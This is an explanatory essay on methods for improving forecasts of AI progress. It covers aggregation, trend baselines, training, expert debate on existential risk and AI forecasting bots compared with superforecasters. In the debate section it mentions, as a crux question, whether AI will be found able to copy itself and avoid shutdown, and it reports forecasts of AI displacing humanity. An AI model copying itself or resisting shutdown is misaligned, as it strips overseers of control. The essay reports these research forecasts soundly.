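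People can also have a motive to make claims that are true. Dario Amodei had the same commercial interest in saying that AI would soon write 90% of code whether or not that was true. At his own company it did, a year late. Suppose a software company tells a small business owner that AI will do her accounts by 2028, and an accountants' association tells her that it never will. Both have something to sell, so she has good reason to discount both claims. But she then has no forecast until she sees how many sets of accounts the software gets right.

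## Which corrections improve forecasts

The small business owner can't wait until 2028 to decide whether to train a new bookkeeper, so she needs a forecast now. Researchers have proposed several ways to make forecasts more accurate. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from questions about politics and economics, and some of the methods have improved AI forecasts much less.

| Correction | Error it targets | Evidence |
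|---|---|---|
| Combining forecasts | Mistakes that differ from person to person | Shown to help, but not against a shared bias |
| Simple rules as a baseline | Judgment that adds nothing to past data | Shown to help if the rule suits the question |
| Training and practice | Badly chosen probabilities | Shown to help in geopolitics, untested on AI |
| Debate between opposed camps | Ignorance of the other side's reasons | Tried twice with little effect |
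| Frequent updating | Out-of-date beliefs | Goes with accuracy in geopolitics, unclear for AGI dates |
| Ranges and sensitivity analysis | One wrong assumption | Plausible but untested |
| Bets and fixed rules | Vague or shifting claims | Make scoring possible, untested as a way to improve accuracy |
| Forecasts by AI systems | The cost of skilled forecasters | Close to the best people on ordinary questions, but poor on AI progress |

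### Combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts cancels the errors that differ from person to person. For any group,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose four people predict scores of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on an accounting test, and the result is 75%. Their average squared error is 125, and averaging their predictions removes all of it, because the average is exactly right. If they had instead predicted 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the variance of their predictions would still be 125, but their average squared error would be 1,025. Averaging would remove only about an eighth of that error, because all four had guessed too low.

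The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median forecast in the 2022 tournament raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is the difference between a typical participant and one who does better than 84% of the others. But most participants erred in the same direction on the AI questions, so their combined forecast still gave only a small probability to AI winning an Olympiad gold medal in 2025.

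Analysts sometimes push a combined forecast further from 50%, on the theory that each person holds only part of the evidence. This often helps, but it would have made the experts' forecast for Olympiad gold worse. Squaring the odds, one way to make the adjustment, would have turned their 8.6% into 0.9% and raised their logarithmic score from 2.45 to 4.7, where lower is better.

A team's accuracy also depends on who is in it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten skilled people it calls Pros. In the summer 2026 round, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

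Combined forecasts can also have different biases on different subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the chance of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. Lowering every technology forecast to correct for this would have made the Olympiad forecasts even less accurate.

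### Simple rules as a baseline

Two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the trend, did at least as well as individual participants in the tournament. Even the combined forecast showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and no signs of beating the trend rule.

The no-change rule's error is the amount a quantity changes, so the rule does well on quantities that change slowly. It also does well on unlikely events. If an event has a 2% chance of happening within a year, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.020, almost as good as the 0.0196 from forecasting 2%. A forecast of 10% does worse, with an expected score of 0.026.

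The same rule of predicting no change fails badly on AI benchmarks. On the four benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey that used percentages, it would have missed the year-end scores by an average of 30 points, while the median respondent missed by 10.

Continuing the trend is a better baseline for AI. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would reach 39 hours at the end of 2026, roughly the working week that Faisal reported in November. If they doubled every seven months, they would reach only 16 hours. A forecaster therefore has to choose the period her trend covers before she sees which period gives the answer she likes. She can still depart from the baseline, but she should be able to name the evidence it leaves out.

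### Training and practice

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in the forecasting tournament that US intelligence services funded from 2011 to 2015. The project identified the first superforecasters.

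The project tested training by randomly assigning forecasters to receive it or not. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported the results in 2016. The course took less than an hour and covered skills such as finding a reference class and averaging several estimates. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Because the training was randomly assigned, this result is some of the best evidence for any correction. Practice also made forecasters more accurate.

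The gain may not carry over to AI. Superforecasters had more practice than almost anyone, but in 2022 they still did worse than domain experts on all four AI capability questions. Even if it does carry over, an 11% improvement would have lowered the superforecasters' Brier score for Olympiad gold only from 0.95 to 0.85, which is still very poor.

The geopolitical tournament asked roughly 500 questions in four years, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been overconfident. But only four of the 2022 tournament's questions about AI capabilities had resolved by mid-2025, nearly three years later. Short-term questions about benchmarks can give faster feedback. Jacob Steinhardt did well in his second year of forecasting benchmarks, after writing about the large misses in the first, but he is only one person and had studied the subject closely.

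*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a new kind of forecasting tournament that includes special preparation for questions about human extinction. The paper treats these as a distinct analytic problem, which implies that the geopolitical course alone would not be enough.

### Debate between opposed camps

Karger reports in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) that months of argument in the 2022 tournament produced only "minimal convergence of beliefs," even though people who disagree might each know something the other side doesn't.

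In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive version, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and wrote to one another. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

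They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Even this narrowing may not have come from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4's release.

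Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

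The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best that will resolve by 2030 is whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

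A question can matter a great deal to one person and still do little for the gap. The institute gives the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her expected estimate afterwards is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

so she can't expect the answer to move her toward the skeptics on average. And if both sides did expect one question to settle most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less.

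Debate was a slow way to produce agreement in both projects, and neither can show whether it made anyone's extinction forecasts more accurate. Its main benefit in the 2023 project was identifying what evidence people would accept. The skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

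### Frequent updating

In the geopolitical tournament, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that the most accurate forecasters revised their estimates often and by small amounts, while less skilled forecasters tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes. The updating may not have caused the accuracy, since people who follow the news closely will both know more and revise more often.

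AGI forecasters also revise their dates, and the direction of their revisions has changed twice. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts 15 forecasters who have published at least two dates under roughly similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Dario Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

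Some of these forecasters had good reasons both times, since progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted and time horizons then began to grow faster. But the same pattern would appear if people gave too much weight to the latest models.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be tested for overreaction. When a forecaster weighs evidence correctly, the expected square of her revision to a probability *p* equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of her uncertainty. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, lowers it to 20% in 2025 and returns to 30% in 2026. Her squared revisions add up to 0.02, but her uncertainty has not fallen, because it is 0.21 at both the start and the end. One such reversal may only mean that the evidence reversed, but if she makes them repeatedly on unrelated questions, she is overreacting.

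FutureSearch's chart can't support this test. The forecasters all saw the same news, so they count for far fewer than 15 independent cases. The chart also rounds their revisions to four dates, and some of their definitions fit only loosely. People whose views stay the same have less reason to publish a second date, so the chart probably makes opinion look more changeable than it is. Nobody can yet say which revisions were improvements, because the AGI forecasts haven't resolved, though the evidence so far has favored those who didn't lengthen their timelines in 2025.

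FutureSearch's author adds that he feels he knows which way he will revise next. If he does, he should revise now. A forecaster can check for this problem by deciding in advance how she will respond to news. Suppose the owner gives AI accounting a 50% chance today. She plans to go up to 70% if the next model makes errors in fewer than four accounts in ten, and down to 30% if it doesn't. That plan is consistent with her 50% only if she thinks the two results are equally likely. If she is nearly sure the model will succeed, her 50% is too low.

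### Ranges instead of single numbers

The Biological Anchors forecast went wrong mainly because of one growth rate. Using a range instead of a single number shows how much an error in that number would change the forecast.

The share of accounts needing corrections has to fall from 60% to below 10% in two years. If *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute and *k* is the factor by which each tenfold increase divides the share needing corrections,

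share in 2028 = 60% / k^(2 log₁₀ g)

Suppose she assumes *g* is 8, slightly below the measured rate in case growth slows, and *k* is 3. The formula gives 8.2%, so her answer is a plain yes.

Next she admits that she doesn't know the growth rate. She keeps 8 as her middle estimate and gives an 80% chance that the rate will be between 4 and 16, using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Growth must be at least 6.5-fold a year to meet the standard, so her forecast falls from a certain yes to about a 65% chance, without any new evidence.

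She was also guessing about *k*. The table varies both numbers.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 26.0% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| 8-fold | 17.2% | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| 16-fold | 11.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

Even 16-fold growth isn't enough if *k* is 2, while 4-fold growth is enough if *k* is 4.5. With all three values of *k* equally likely, her overall probability falls to about 53%. She has read a great deal about computing power, but the table shows that she would learn more by giving the same accounts to several past models and measuring how quickly their errors fell.

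This kind of sensitivity analysis takes little effort, and it would have drawn attention to algorithmic progress in Ajeya Cotra's model. But no one has tested it, as they have training, by randomly assigning some forecasters to use it. It also can't correct a range that excludes the true value or a formula with the wrong shape. There is some reason to hope that forecasters can set adequate ranges, since about four-fifths of the AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals for benchmark scores contained the result.

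### Bets and fixed rules

Two people who bet have to agree on the wording, the date and usually a judge. This prevents disputes like the one over Ray Kurzweil's predictions, which one grader scored at 86% and another at 7%. The owner could get the same benefit without betting money by naming now the accountant who will check 100 sets of accounts in December 2028, and writing down that only wrong figures count as errors.

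It is less clear that betting makes people more accurate. Christiano raised his estimate while preparing his bet on Olympiad gold, but only to 8%, so the prospect of a public record may have helped a little.

Money can also distort what people are willing to forecast. Suppose Ada and Ben each set aside $100 for an even bet on AGI within 20 years. The winner will receive $200, but $100 invested at 5% a year would have grown to about $265. Unless they invest the stakes, Ada could be certain of winning and still do better by refusing the bet, so nobody could infer her confidence from her refusal.

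Real stakes also give people a reason to exploit the wording of the rules for deciding an outcome. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that traders in prediction markets are always trying to game these rules. Checking a forecast requires fixed rules, but they have to be written with great care.

### Forecasts by AI systems

A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, according to Alexander. AI systems can answer one much more cheaply and have improved quickly.

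The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people on ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

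"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, and the confidence intervals were wide. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with forecasts people made at one point in time. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters had also raised the problem that, when so many systems enter, one may pass the mark by chance. But the median forecast of a group is harder to beat than the forecasts of most of its members.

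Questions from prediction platforms have a further weakness, because forecasters see the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, most of them AI systems. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, so a program that copied the price would have beaten nearly all of them. None reliably did better than the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

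Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving its Pros and the bots the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that by spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The summer gap of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance. But Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

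In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through past scores and predicted that AI would match human superforecasters in late 2026. Nate Silver had expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, predicted parity in June 2026 on data questions and in August on market questions. AI systems reached it in May and July respectively. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had forecast when AI would beat the benchmark, a slightly higher standard, and their median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The simple trend will probably prove more accurate than any of these medians.

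Some individual skeptics changed their minds just as fast. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, although he works with a company that makes AI forecasters. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament.

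These corrections have not yet fixed forecasts of AI. Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly." Early in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and OpenAI solved one in September. A system that learns from how often similar things have happened will tend to underestimate progress when it speeds up, as people do, so adding such systems to a human crowd won't cancel the error.

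The owner might also want to ask a conditional question, such as how likely reliable AI accounting is if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. It is now preparing a new test. It also uses a computer strategy game to study cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

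### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

Accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions was almost unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risk. The results so far therefore don't support using a forecaster's record to decide whether to trust her on questions that won't resolve for decades.

So superforecasters' record is not a reason to put more trust in their low estimates of extinction risk, nor is the fact that experts expected more of AI in 2022 a reason to put more trust in their high ones. If accuracy were strongly correlated with a particular view of the risks, the data should have shown it, because with 169 people a correlation of about 0.15 is enough to distinguish from chance.

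A weaker link could still exist. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, and luck in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14, too small to detect.

More questions from the tournament and the 2023 debate will resolve in 2030. The results may show who better understands AI over several years, but a good record on what AI can do by 2030 would not settle most of the disagreement in that debate, which was about what powerful AI would do after it arrived. Both camps thought it would probably arrive by 2100. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.
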